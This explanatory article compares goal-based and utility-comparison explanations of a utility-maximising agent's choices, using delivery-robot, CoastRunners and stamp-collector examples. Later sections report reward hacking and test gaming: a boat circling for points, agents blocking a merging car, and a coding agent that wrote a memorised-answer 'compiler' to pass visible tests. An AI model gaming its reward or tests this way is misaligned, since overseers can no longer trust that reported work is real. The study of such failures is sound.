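# Explaining a utility-maximising agent's choice by its goal or by comparing outcomes

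## The two kinds of answer and the terms needed to compare them

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a utility-maximising agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of its actions and takes the action whose outcomes have the highest utility on average. When people ask why it took an action, it can name the goal that the action served, or it can say that the outcome it chose had a higher utility than another. Both answers can be true of the same action, but a person learns different things from them about what the agent is pursuing. This difference matters most when the agent is pursuing the wrong thing, because an explanation is one way a person might notice the fault.

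A robot has to carry a book from a library to a reader's desk in another building. It can go through a covered corridor, which takes six minutes, or across an open courtyard, which takes four minutes but has a one-in-ten chance of rain that would soak the book. The robot takes the corridor, and the reader asks why. The robot could give a goal-based explanation, "Because my goal was to get the book to your desk", or a utility comparison, "Because the corridor had a higher expected utility than the courtyard, 8 against 7".

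### Outcomes, utilities and goals

An outcome, or world, is a full description of how things turn out after an action, side effects included. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, require the set of outcomes to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and that its actions may affect. For the robot this means at least the arrival time and the state of the book. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Suppose the robot has this one:

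| Outcome | Is the book on the desk? | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Dry book on the desk after four minutes | Yes | 10 |
| Dry book on the desk after six minutes | Yes | 8 |
| Dry book still in the library | No | 0 |
| Soaked book on the desk after four minutes | Yes | −20 |

An action often has several possible outcomes, so the agent compares expected utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. The corridor is certain to lead to a dry book after six minutes, so its expected utility is 8. The courtyard's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and that of staying in the library is 0.

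In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz uses "utility" for everything that motivates an agent, including cravings and moral commitments, so utility in this sense is not the same as pleasure or welfare. Schwarz adds that describing an agent's desires this way does not imply approval of them.

A goal is a condition that an outcome either meets or fails to meet, such as "the book is on the desk". The middle column of the table sorts the outcomes this way. Wellman and Doyle point out that a goal gives a planning program no basis for choosing between two plans that both achieve it, and no guidance when no plan can. Both of the robot's routes put the book on the desk for certain, so the goal alone cannot have determined which one it chose. The utility column ranks all four outcomes, and it places a soaked book on the desk, which meets the goal, below a dry book left in the library, which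 does not. Wellman and Doyle make the same point with a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get them sooner or later, may get more or fewer of them, and may slip on a peel along the way, so many outcomes with bananas are worse for it than many without.

How much can a goal express, then? Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, give an exact answer. Let every outcome that meets goal G have the high utility H, and every other outcome the low utility L. The expected utility of a plan is then

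H × P(G) + L × (1 − P(G)) = L + (H − L) × P(G),

where P(G) is the probability that the plan achieves the goal. Whatever plan makes the goal most probable also has the highest expected utility. Haddawy and Hanks had shown in earlier work that two-valued functions of this kind are the only ones for which the match holds. An agent whose whole objective is one goal is therefore a utility maximiser with just two levels of utility. A book robot built like that would be indifferent between six minutes and six hours, and between a dry book and a wet one.

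Designers have still had good reasons to use goals. A goal is short to state, and a planner can work backwards from it. Specifying a complete utility function requires finding out preferences over all gambles among all possible outcomes, which Haddawy and Hanks call "a daunting task". They reviewed the proceedings of three planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996. Of the 67 papers that reported a planning algorithm and made clear what counted as success, 55 used plain goal satisfaction.

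An agent with a richer utility function can still name goals truthfully. Wellman and Doyle define a condition as a goal for an agent if, other things being equal, the agent likes outcomes that meet the condition at least as much as outcomes that do not. "The book is on the desk" and "the book is dry" both fit this definition. But other things are often not equal, and Wellman and Doyle note that achieving a goal may fail to raise expected utility because of what comes with it. The robot can therefore name a real goal and leave out the consideration that decided its choice.

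A separate word, objective, is therefore useful for whatever the agent actually pursues. Someone may have written the objective down as a goal, a utility function or a reward function (a rule that scores an agent's situations or steps, used to train the agent or plan its actions), or the agent may have learned it without anyone writing it down. Getting the book to the desk is part of the robot's objective, but far from all of it.

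Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, compared goals and numeric scores as material for explanations. Langley observed that goals provide explicit end points for chains of actions, while numeric evaluation functions, which add up weighted features of a situation, show how plans handle trade-offs. A goal can explain why the robot called the lift and then opened a fire door, but it does not explain the two extra minutes. Designers can also combine the two, and Langley described an earlier architecture that attaches functions to goals and uses their weighted sum to plan. For all such explanations, Langley requires the agent to report the reasons on which it acted, rather than a plausible story made up afterwards.

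### Why this rather than that

The value of an answer also depends on the question. Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?". The "that" is the foil, the alternative that the question names or implies. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India, rather than another country with the same drought, had a famine. To explain that, one might cite the Indian government's failure to store food. Lipton proposes that in many cases a contrastive explanation cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

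A cause that the two cases share does not explain why one happened rather than the other. Lipton borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Lewis wanted to be where he had good friends, and this desire was a cause of his going to Monash. He also had good friends in Oxford, so the desire does not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. An invitation from Monash does explain it, provided that Oxford sent none. *Contrastive Explanation*, a book chapter from 2012, gives a simpler example in which Adam is so hungry that he would eat whatever Eve handed him. His hunger explains why he ate the apple rather than giving it back, but not why he ate the apple rather than a pear.

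The robot's goal is a partial explanation, like Adam's hunger. It explains why the robot took the corridor rather than staying in the library, but not why it took the corridor rather than the courtyard.

Contrastive questions are especially useful for finding a fault. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke and an owner who receives a complete explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes in that explanation also make the car run normally, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. The owner does better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally. A person who suspects that an agent's objective is faulty is in much the same position, because the goal of delivering books helps explain both the good deliveries and the bad ones.

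Two of the problems Lipton leaves open bear on agents. The first is that his account works best when both cases really exist, as with two patients of whom one fell ill. An agent never carries out the action it rejected, so it can only compare predicted outcomes, and any mistake in its predictions carries over into the explanation. The second is that there are usually several differences, some favouring one action and some the other. Taking the corridor adds two minutes to the robot's trip, which lowers utility by 2 units, but avoids a one-in-ten chance of utility dropping from 10 to −20, which is worth 3 units. An itemised comparison is a utility comparison that also shows how much each feature of the outcomes contributed to the difference. Here it shows 3 units in the corridor's favour because of the rain and 2 against it because of the time, whereas the bare comparison gives only the net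 difference of 1.

People seldom say which foil they have in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg's *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered that banks were where the money was. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. The paper also cites a 2019 survey by Miller, who thought the contrastive nature of explanation was perhaps the most important lesson that builders of explainable systems could take from the social sciences.

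To find out how listeners guess the foil, Besch and Gerstenberg gave 15 short scenarios to 200 people. One group read a why-question about an event and chose which of three foils they thought the questioner meant. Other groups judged which alternative could happen next, which was closest to the event, or which could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foils best, accounting for 67% of the variation, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for what could happen next. This kind of judgement accounted for less of the variation in language models' choices, at 37% for GPT-5.2 and almost none for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. An agent that guesses the wrong foil can give a true answer that is of no use to the person who asked.

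Whether a question is contrastive is separate from whether the answer cites a goal or a utility. If asked "why the corridor rather than the courtyard?", the robot might say "because the book had to arrive dry". This answer cites a goal, and it distinguishes the routes because only the corridor is sure to meet that goal. If asked "why the corridor?", the robot might say that nothing else it could do scored higher, which is a utility comparison with every other option as the foil. An experimenter who compares a goal answer without a foil to a utility answer with one has changed two things at once, and cannot tell which of them affected listeners' preferences.

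### What the numbers mean

The robot's scores of 8 for the corridor and 7 for the courtyard depend on a zero and a unit that are set by convention. Schwarz compares utility with temperature. Twenty degrees is twice ten degrees in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Similarly, if a function U represents an agent's preferences, so does a × U + b for any positive a and any b, and the ranking of actions by expected utility stays the same. Multiplying the robot's utilities by 100 widens the corridor's lead from 1 to 100, while subtracting 7 from the original utilities gives the corridor 1 and the courtyard 0. The robot is the same in either case, so the size of the gap means nothing until someone specifies a unit.

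The order of the outcomes alone does not determine the robot's choice, though. If the utility of the soaked book rises from −20 to −1, the four outcomes keep their order, but the courtyard's expected utility becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9, and the robot chooses the courtyard. Every permitted change of scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility. With the original values, the risk of rain counted one and a half times as much as the lost time (3 against 2), and this holds in any unit.

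Such facts can also be stated as choices. If the chance of rain is p, the courtyard is worth 10 − 30p, which exceeds 8 when p is below one in fifteen. The statement "I would have crossed the courtyard if the chance of rain had been under one in fifteen" uses no unit of utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles this way in 1944 to derive utilities from preferences. They proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions (for example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), a utility function represents them and is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point. Because the method derives utilities from choices, "it had higher utility" may seem merely to restate the choice.

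### When the objective is wrong

A bad choice can come from a bad prediction as well as from a bad objective. The robot's expected loss of 3 units from rain came from a one-in-ten chance of losing 30, but a one-in-five chance of losing 15 would give the same figure. Even an itemised comparison must therefore show probabilities and utilities separately for a person to find out which is wrong. The two kinds of error also need different remedies. Schwarz recalls David Hume's view that evidence and argument can change beliefs but not basic desires. A better forecast may lead the robot to cross the courtyard, but on Hume's view no fact about the weather could show that the robot gives too much or too little weight to wet books.

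A misspecified objective is a written or learned objective that ranks some outcomes differently from how its designers would. If the designers had left the state of the book out of the utility function, the robot would cross the courtyard in any weather and count every soaked book as a success.

A hard-to-fix objective is one that people know or suspect is wrong but struggle to correct, either because nobody can write the right one or because the agent gains by keeping the old one.

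## A delivery robot and a racing boat whose utility functions leave something out

A robot delivers parcels inside a house. Its designers gave it a utility function that assigns 100 to a delivered parcel and subtracts 1 for every minute the trip takes. The robot can choose between two routes. The hall takes 5 minutes, but a vase stands in the way and the robot is certain to knock it over. The corridor takes 12 minutes, and nothing breaks. The robot goes through the hall, because 100 − 5 = 95 is more than 100 − 12 = 88. The owner would also have subtracted 50 for the vase, and so would have preferred the corridor by 88 to 45.

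The vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. They observe that an objective covering one aspect of the environment implicitly expresses indifference to everything else. An agent with such an objective may cause a great deal of damage for a tiny gain on its task, in this case seven minutes.

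### What the owner can learn from each answer

If the owner asks why the robot went through the hall, the robot can truthfully say "My goal was to deliver the parcel". That answer would also have been true if the robot had taken the corridor. A robot with the owner's own utility function would have left the vase alone and given the same answer. The owner therefore cannot tell from this answer whether the robot's utility function includes vases.

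A utility comparison does better if the owner knows how much the robot values delivery and time. Let v be the unknown amount that the robot subtracts for a broken vase, so that the hall is worth 95 − v to the robot. If the robot says only that the hall had higher utility than the corridor, the owner can infer that 95 − v > 88, so v is less than 7. This is far below 50, which is enough to show that the objective is wrong.

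How much the owner learns depends on the foil:

| Foil | Foil's utility | What "the hall scored higher" implies | Would the owner's figure of 50 fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 12 minutes | 88 | v is less than 7 | No |
| Path around the house, 30 minutes | 70 | v is less than 25 | No |
| Detour by road, 60 minutes | 40 | v is less than 55 | Yes |
| Not delivering the parcel | 0 | v is less than 95 | Yes |

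The limit is tighter when the foil's utility is closer to that of the chosen route. With the detour by road as the foil, the comparison is true but useless, because the owner would also rather lose the vase than wait an hour. The last row corresponds to the goal-based answer. An owner who asks "why not the corridor?" has picked a good foil without calculation, by naming the route they would have taken. A robot that picks its own foil might choose a less helpful one.

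If the robot also quotes its totals, "95 against 88", an owner who knows only that delivery is worth 100 can replace the inequality with equations. The corridor's total gives 100 − 12m = 88, so each minute subtracts m = 1. The hall's total gives 100 − 5 − v = 95, so the vase's penalty is v = 0. But the owner must already suspect the vase to think of doing this calculation, because 95 looks like an ordinary score.

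An itemised comparison, "delivery 0, time +7, vase 0", makes the sum unnecessary. The zero for the vase is the fault. But the robot's utility function has no term for the vase, so if the robot listed only the function's terms, it would report "delivery 0, time +7" and the owner would have to notice the missing item. To include "vase 0", the robot would need to start from a description of the two outcomes and look up a weight for each difference. Researchers have built game-playing agents that itemise their comparisons automatically.

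The owner should also check what the robot predicted. If it had put the chance of breaking the vase at one in ten, its choice of the hall over the corridor would show only that 0.1 × v is less than 7, so v could be anything below 70. Even a robot that valued the vase at 50, as the owner does, would have expected 95 − 5 = 90 from the hall and chosen it. In that case the error would be in the robot's forecast rather than its utility function.

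### Why one repair exposes the next omission

Suppose the owner adds a penalty of 50 for a broken vase. The hall route's utility falls from 95 to 45, below the corridor's 88. The garden route, which takes 8 minutes and crosses a flower bed, was previously second with a utility of 92. It now ranks first, so the robot takes it and tramples the flowers. If the owner had asked for the robot's second choice as well as its first, they would have learned about the flower bed before adding the penalty.

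Amodei and colleagues accept that designers can penalise a robot for breaking a vase if they foresee the danger. But they point out that the robot might damage many other things, for example by shorting out an electrical socket or scratching a wall. They consider a general penalty for changing the environment, so that nobody has to list every fragile object. The simplest version bases the penalty on how far the world is from its initial state, but an agent with this penalty would also resist changes that other people make.

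In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who gives a robot a utility function that mentions only some of the attributes of the world the person cares about. Resources are limited, so the robot can raise one attribute further by lowering another. They prove that if the robot keeps improving its score until the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its utility function, and score higher.

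Adding a missing attribute to the utility function protects that attribute, but the theorem still applies to those that remain missing. The theorem requires attributes to compete, so a vase in a room that no route crosses is safe. The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but its utility function includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, overall utility rises at first and eventually falls below where it started.

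As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the person revise the utility function at regular intervals. In their model, this can leave the person better off even though every version is incomplete. The delivery robot's owner could do the same by correcting the robot after each accident, as long as the damage is tolerable and the robot does not gain by resisting correction.

The owner can improve the robot's utility function without knowing the vase's exact price. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing a utility to see whether the decision changes. The robot's choice between the hall and the corridor changes when the penalty for breaking the vase passes 7, so a penalty of 8 would work as well as 50. But a penalty of 8 would fail in a house where the safe route takes 20 minutes, because the robot would score 87 for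 breaking the vase and 80 for sparing it.

### Comparisons as inequalities on the weights

The reasoning about the vase works for any utility function that adds up weighted features. Write the utility of an outcome x as

U(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x),

where each f measures a feature, such as minutes or broken vases, and each w is its weight. If an agent ranks outcome A above outcome B, then

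w₁(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + … + wₖ(fₖ(A) − fₖ(B)) > 0.

This is one linear inequality on the weights. For the hall and the corridor, the difference is 0 in deliveries, −7 in minutes and +1 in broken vases. Because the deliveries are equal, the comparison doesn't show how much the robot values delivering parcels. It shows only that the robot's utility function penalises a broken vase less than seven extra minutes. An owner can use this even without knowing the size of the penalty for each minute.

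Each further comparison rules out more combinations of weights. If a robot keeps breaking vases, its owner can infer only upper limits on what a vase is worth to it. To find a lower limit, the owner would need to see it accept a delay to spare one. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives an example with limits on both sides. A delivery robot takes a two-step detour to avoid mud, so its penalty for crossing the mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. In another layout, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, and the robot drives straight through, so the mud penalty can be no larger than that for four steps. The actual mud penalty equals that for three steps.

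Working out a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and people can do it to some extent. Lee and colleagues showed 216 people demonstrations of robots in three small grid worlds and asked them to draw the robots' best paths in new layouts. They got 86% of the easy layouts right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. The researchers also tried choosing demonstrations that contradicted what a learner would probably expect by that stage. Compared with a simpler method, this raised the score on hard layouts from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. All the participants knew from the start which features counted and only had to infer the weights. The parcel robot's owner has a harder task, which is to work out whether the vase counts at all.

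People who think about costs may also predict robots better than people who think about the task. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked 25 of 39 participants to write down their reasoning while learning how two robots behaved. Fifteen of them reasoned mostly about the costs of features and the trade-offs between them. They predicted the robots' paths better than most of the others, including the four who mainly restated the task or the instructions. These groups are tiny, and people who notice trade-offs may simply be better at such puzzles. Narayan also cites earlier work in which people found lists of numerical rewards and costs overwhelming when the robot's behaviour was complex, so an itemised comparison with forty rows could overwhelm people too.

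### Testing a robot by asking for its preferences

If comparisons constrain an agent's weights, a person can choose comparisons in advance and use them to test the agent. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, describe this as a kind of driver's test for robots. They count a robot as exactly aligned with a person in a given environment if everything it would do there is optimal under the person's reward function. So the robot's weights may differ from the person's, as long as the difference never leads to a worse choice in that environment.

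The tester begins with the person's reward function and works out which actions are optimal in each situation. Each pairing of an optimal action with a worse one gives an inequality that the robot's weights should satisfy. The tester discards the many redundant inequalities and, for each one left, asks the robot which of two courses of action it prefers. Brown and colleagues prove that a robot whose answers satisfy all the inequalities is aligned in that environment.

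In one example, a robot on an island gains 50 for reaching a green cell and loses 1 for each white cell and 50 for each water cell. Two questions are enough, one to check that the robot would rather reach the green cell than wander over more white cells, and one to check that it would rather cross white cells than water.

The inequalities have to be strict. A robot with a weight of zero on everything is indifferent between all actions, so any behaviour, including perfect behaviour, is consistent with its reward function. The parcel robot is similarly indifferent between two 12-minute routes when one of them breaks a vase, so it might take the harmless one by chance. If the owner asks whether it strictly prefers that route, the truthful answer is no. Brown and colleagues show that a tester who can only watch a robot's actions can never verify exact alignment, because the robot might act differently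 the next time it is in the same situation.

They also consider a tester who can ask for reward values. If the reward function has k weights, the tester can recover all of them by asking for at most k well-chosen values and solving linear equations. The owner used a special case of this method with the totals 95 and 88.

The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The robot must choose rationally according to some reward function and answer questions according to the same function. That function must also be a weighted sum of features that the robot and the person share, which Brown and colleagues call their biggest assumption. They argue that the features can be very complex, and that newer methods let robots detect when their own features fail to account for a person's instructions. Still, the test can show that a robot gives a known feature the wrong weight, but it will not reveal a feature,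 such as flower beds, that both the robot and the tester have left out.

When the person cannot write down a reward function, Brown and colleagues first ask them to compare pairs of outcomes, then build the test from the answers. They tried this in a driving simulator. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of these tests needed only six questions. In a pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

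A pass also applies only to the environment in which the robot was tested. A robot whose utility function subtracts 8 for a broken vase would pass in the original house if the hall and the corridor were the only routes, but would fail if the corridor took 20 minutes. Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can be enough to test a robot across a whole family of environments with the same reward function, but the tester must be able to construct any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

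### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure caused by a scoring rule with a missing term. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

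The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

The agent could not explain itself, but its designers knew the scoring rule and could have worked out what each kind of answer would be. "My goal was to finish the race" would have been false. "My goal was to score as many points as possible" would have been true, but the designers would have learned nothing new from it, since they had chosen the score themselves. It might even have reassured them before they saw what the boat did in the lagoon, because they expected a high-scoring boat to finish the race.

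The comparison "circling in the lagoon scored higher than finishing the race" contradicts this belief. People can see that the ranking is wrong without knowing the value of a target. An itemised comparison would also show the cause, because the whole difference would come from targets and none of it from finishing. As with the parcel robot, the choice of foil matters. "Circling here scored higher than circling elsewhere" would also be true, but it wouldn't reveal the wrong ranking.

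Anyone watching the boat could see that something had gone wrong, so explanations of this kind were most useful for finding out why. Someone could have used them to predict the problem only by imagining, before training began, that the boat might stay in the lagoon, and comparing its score there with the score for finishing the race.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which designers give along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each position has a value and the reward is the change in value between positions. If rewards count equally whenever they arrive, a boat then gains nothing from any loop that returns it to where it started, including loops that nobody has thought of. Points for distance along the course, with an equal loss for going backwards, would work this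 way.

### Are more capable agents more likely to exploit the gap?

The boat did badly in the race because it was good at scoring points. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether this was a general pattern. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID pandemic policy, blood glucose control, and an Atari game. They paired each flawed function with a "true" one representing what the designers wanted. They then trained agents of different sizes on the flawed functions and scored them on the true ones.

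In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly once the agent passed a certain size. One case involved cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the flawed function rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the merging car on the slip road so that the many more cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

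Agents of every size had the same reward function, but the larger ones found a high-reward outcome that the smaller ones had missed. A designer could have compared merging with stopping while the small agent was still merging properly, but only by thinking of a stopped car as a foil.

There was no such harm in the other four cases. In four of the nine, the flawed function had the right considerations but the wrong weights, and true reward fell in only one of these. In the remaining five, it used different considerations or measured them over only part of the setting, and true reward fell in four. One of those four left out the political cost of pandemic restrictions. Pan and colleagues constructed the cases by hand, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that leaving the vase out of a utility function is more dangerous than giving it slightly too little weight.

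Studies of language models have since given mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one environment, models exploited flaws in their reward only above a certain size, a threshold like those Pan and colleagues found. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the boat's failure into a small test in which an agent moves around a track and collects reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. A separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want.

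In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of this track without stating the aim. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow and scored about 13 on the hidden measure. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out the goal for itself, completed laps and scored 48. A related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9. Telling it to complete laps raised its score to 22, still below Qwen3-235B-Thinking's.

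Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. All of them settled on stepping back and forth, so greater size did not help within this range. The two largest trained models earned about 22 from the loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned 24 by completing laps. The reward function hardly distinguishes the two behaviours, so, unlike in CoastRunners, "the loop scored higher than a lap" would probably be false here. The models had found an easy source of reward early in training and never tried the alternative.

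In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, the opposite of the trend Pan and colleagues found, although no model had a gap of zero. The gap also grew with task size, with its 90th percentile rising by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

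One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. "My goal was to pass the tests" would be true of both this program and a working compiler, just as "my goal was to deliver the parcel" is true of both routes through the house. But the gap also includes honest failures, where an agent tried to build the whole system and could not get the parts to work together. Stronger models may have smaller gaps because they are better programmers, not because they are less inclined to exploit the tests.

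Training may matter more than size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model given further reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward). The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such evaluations. The review calls this evidence suggestive. It does not infer a general effect of size from the rates of different models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

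## A stamp-collecting machine: does "higher utility" explain a choice or restate it?

The CoastRunners boat had a scoring rule before it learned to circle the lagoon, so its designers could check what scored higher without looking at what the boat chose. For many agents, nobody has such a rule. An observer instead works out a utility function that fits the agent's choices and then uses it to explain those choices, which risks being circular.

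The AI researcher Nate Soares illustrates the problem with a story about a robot that collects stamps. When people offer it trinkets, it always picks whatever will leave it with the most stamps, and it ignores dice and bottle caps unless it expects to trade them for stamps soon. Some philosophers call it a stamp collector. Then they discover that it runs a program and knows the world only through a few sensors. They reason that because the robot has no access to its real inventory, it cannot be trying to fill that inventory and must instead be trying to raise the stamp counter, a number in its memory.

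This is wrong for two reasons. The program has no more direct access to its memory than to its inventory, since both are physical things that its actions can change. The philosophers also assume the ability they set out to explain. They wanted to know how a machine could choose outcomes with more stamps, and they answered that it chooses outcomes with a higher counter, which is like saying that a wall is red because it is made of tiny red atoms.

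A real explanation of the robot's choice describes its program. The program uses sensor data to build a model of the world, including the number of stamps in the inventory. For each available action, it predicts how many stamps the robot would then have, and it outputs the action with the highest prediction. Someone could also build a robot that predicts the value of its stamp counter and picks the action that raises it most. The two robots behave alike as long as the counter matches the number of stamps.

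Someone therefore offers the robot either one stamp, or no stamps and ten added to its counter. It takes the stamp. The philosophers conclude that refusing to let anyone tamper with the counter must be worth more than ten units of "stampyness". The robot turns down an astronomically large increase too, so they decide that the stampyness of refusing grows with the offer. When it also refuses to have the counter set to its maximum, they propose a "micro-stampyness" that the robot receives at the moment of choosing, and their theory is now compatible with any choice the robot could make.

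People argue in the same way about human motives, for example when they say that a mother who jumps in front of a car to save her child must have got more pleasure from jumping. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the claim that people pursue only their own welfare needs data and argument, and a loose use of the word "utility" cannot make it true.

### A utility function for any behaviour

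Any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, because the function could rank that history above all others. The page refers to an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who shows how to construct such a function:

1. List what the agent does in every situation, where a situation is a history h of everything it has observed and done so far.
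2. Let U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action that the agent takes after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 for every other action.
3. Add up these values over time. The agent gets 1 at every step, which is the most anyone could get. An agent that ever acted differently would get less.

If some actions end the agent's run early, a different agent might give up a point now to collect more later. To prevent this, the function can give 0 at every step after the first departure from the list.

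The construction works for a robot whose motors follow a random-number generator. The utility function assigns 1 to each twitch the robot makes and, if the robot breaks down, to breaking down at that moment.

For the parcel robot that knocked over the vase, Shah's function gives the hall 1 and every other route 0. Had the robot taken the corridor, the function would have given the corridor 1 and the hall 0. "The route I took had higher utility" is true in both cases, so the owner learns nothing from it. The same comparison was informative earlier because the owner knew the form of the utility function and lacked only the penalty for a broken vase. Shah's function has no weights to find, so an itemised comparison would list only the fact that the robot took the hall. Choosing the foil well does not help either, because every foil scores 0.

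A goal-based explanation can be just as empty. Shah's utility function has only two values, which makes it equivalent to a single goal, "to do exactly what I did". That goal explains nothing, and a goal invented after the fact can come close to it. If the owner points out that the corridor would also have led to the desk, the robot might reply that its goal was to deliver the parcel within six minutes. If the owner then mentions another route that takes six minutes, the robot might add that it wanted to go through the hall. Each addition fits the goal more closely to what the robot did but makes it less useful for predicting what the robot will do next.

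The construction depends on letting utility vary with the agent's whole history, including its own actions. Suppose an agent pays a cent to swap a cherry for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. It ends up with a cherry again and three cents less. No utility function fits this behaviour if utility depends only on the agent's final fruit and money, and more money is better. But a utility function that depends on the history can fit it, because the agent may value going round in circles. So a utility comparison explains more when the speaker has fixed in advance what utility can depend on.

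Shah argues that theorems about consistent choice are not enough to show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, because the theorems leave open what an agent's preferences are about. One reply is that the way people train AI systems fills this gap, since scoring later outcomes weeds out agents that waste energy running in circles. Shah accepts that people may well build goal-directed systems, but regards this as a prediction about people rather than a consequence of the theorems.

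### Utilities that a program computes

The parcel robot's program calculates a number for each route and picks the route with the largest. "The hall had higher utility" therefore describes a step in the process that moved the robot. The owner can test this by adding a penalty for a broken vase. If the penalty is large enough, the robot stops taking the hall. The twitching robot contains no such number, so editing Shah's function would not change its behaviour.

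The comparison is not circular here because the program stored its weights before it made the choice. Someone can read them, and they also apply to routes the robot has never taken. But the robot must use these weights to choose its route. A designer could build a robot that looks up its route in a fixed table and calculates utilities only when somebody asks for a reason. Even if its comparisons were correct every time, they would not meet Langley's requirement that an agent report the reasons on which it acted.

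Even a utility function that only summarises choices can be useful if it is short. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a full record of an agent's choices between them has 45 entries. If the choices are consistent, a ranking of the ten outcomes reproduces all 45. The agent may also choose between gambles on those outcomes. There are infinitely many pairs of gambles, but ten utilities can predict every choice if the agent meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

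An observer can estimate the ten numbers from some of the choices and use them to predict the rest, as researchers have done with language models. Because those predictions could be wrong, "this outcome has higher utility" is a stronger claim than "the agent chose it". With Shah's function, an observer who has only watched the agent cannot fill in the entry for a new situation until the agent has acted.

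### Mentalists and behaviourists in economics

Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether utilities cause choices or only summarise them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two views. Behaviourists hold that preferences and utilities only redescribe patterns in what people do. Mentalists hold that they are real mental states, as real as the electrons that physicists cannot observe directly. If Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino, a mentalist takes "he preferred coffee" to name a mental state that caused him to go, while a behaviourist takes it to mean roughly that he chooses coffee when he can get it.

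Dietrich and List defend mentalism. They argue that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories refer to, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. Physicists, for example, believed in particles that they had not yet detected. The best theories of economic choice refer to preferences and beliefs, so economists should treat these as real too, even if the only evidence for them is people's choices. Archaeologists similarly have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how ancient people lived.

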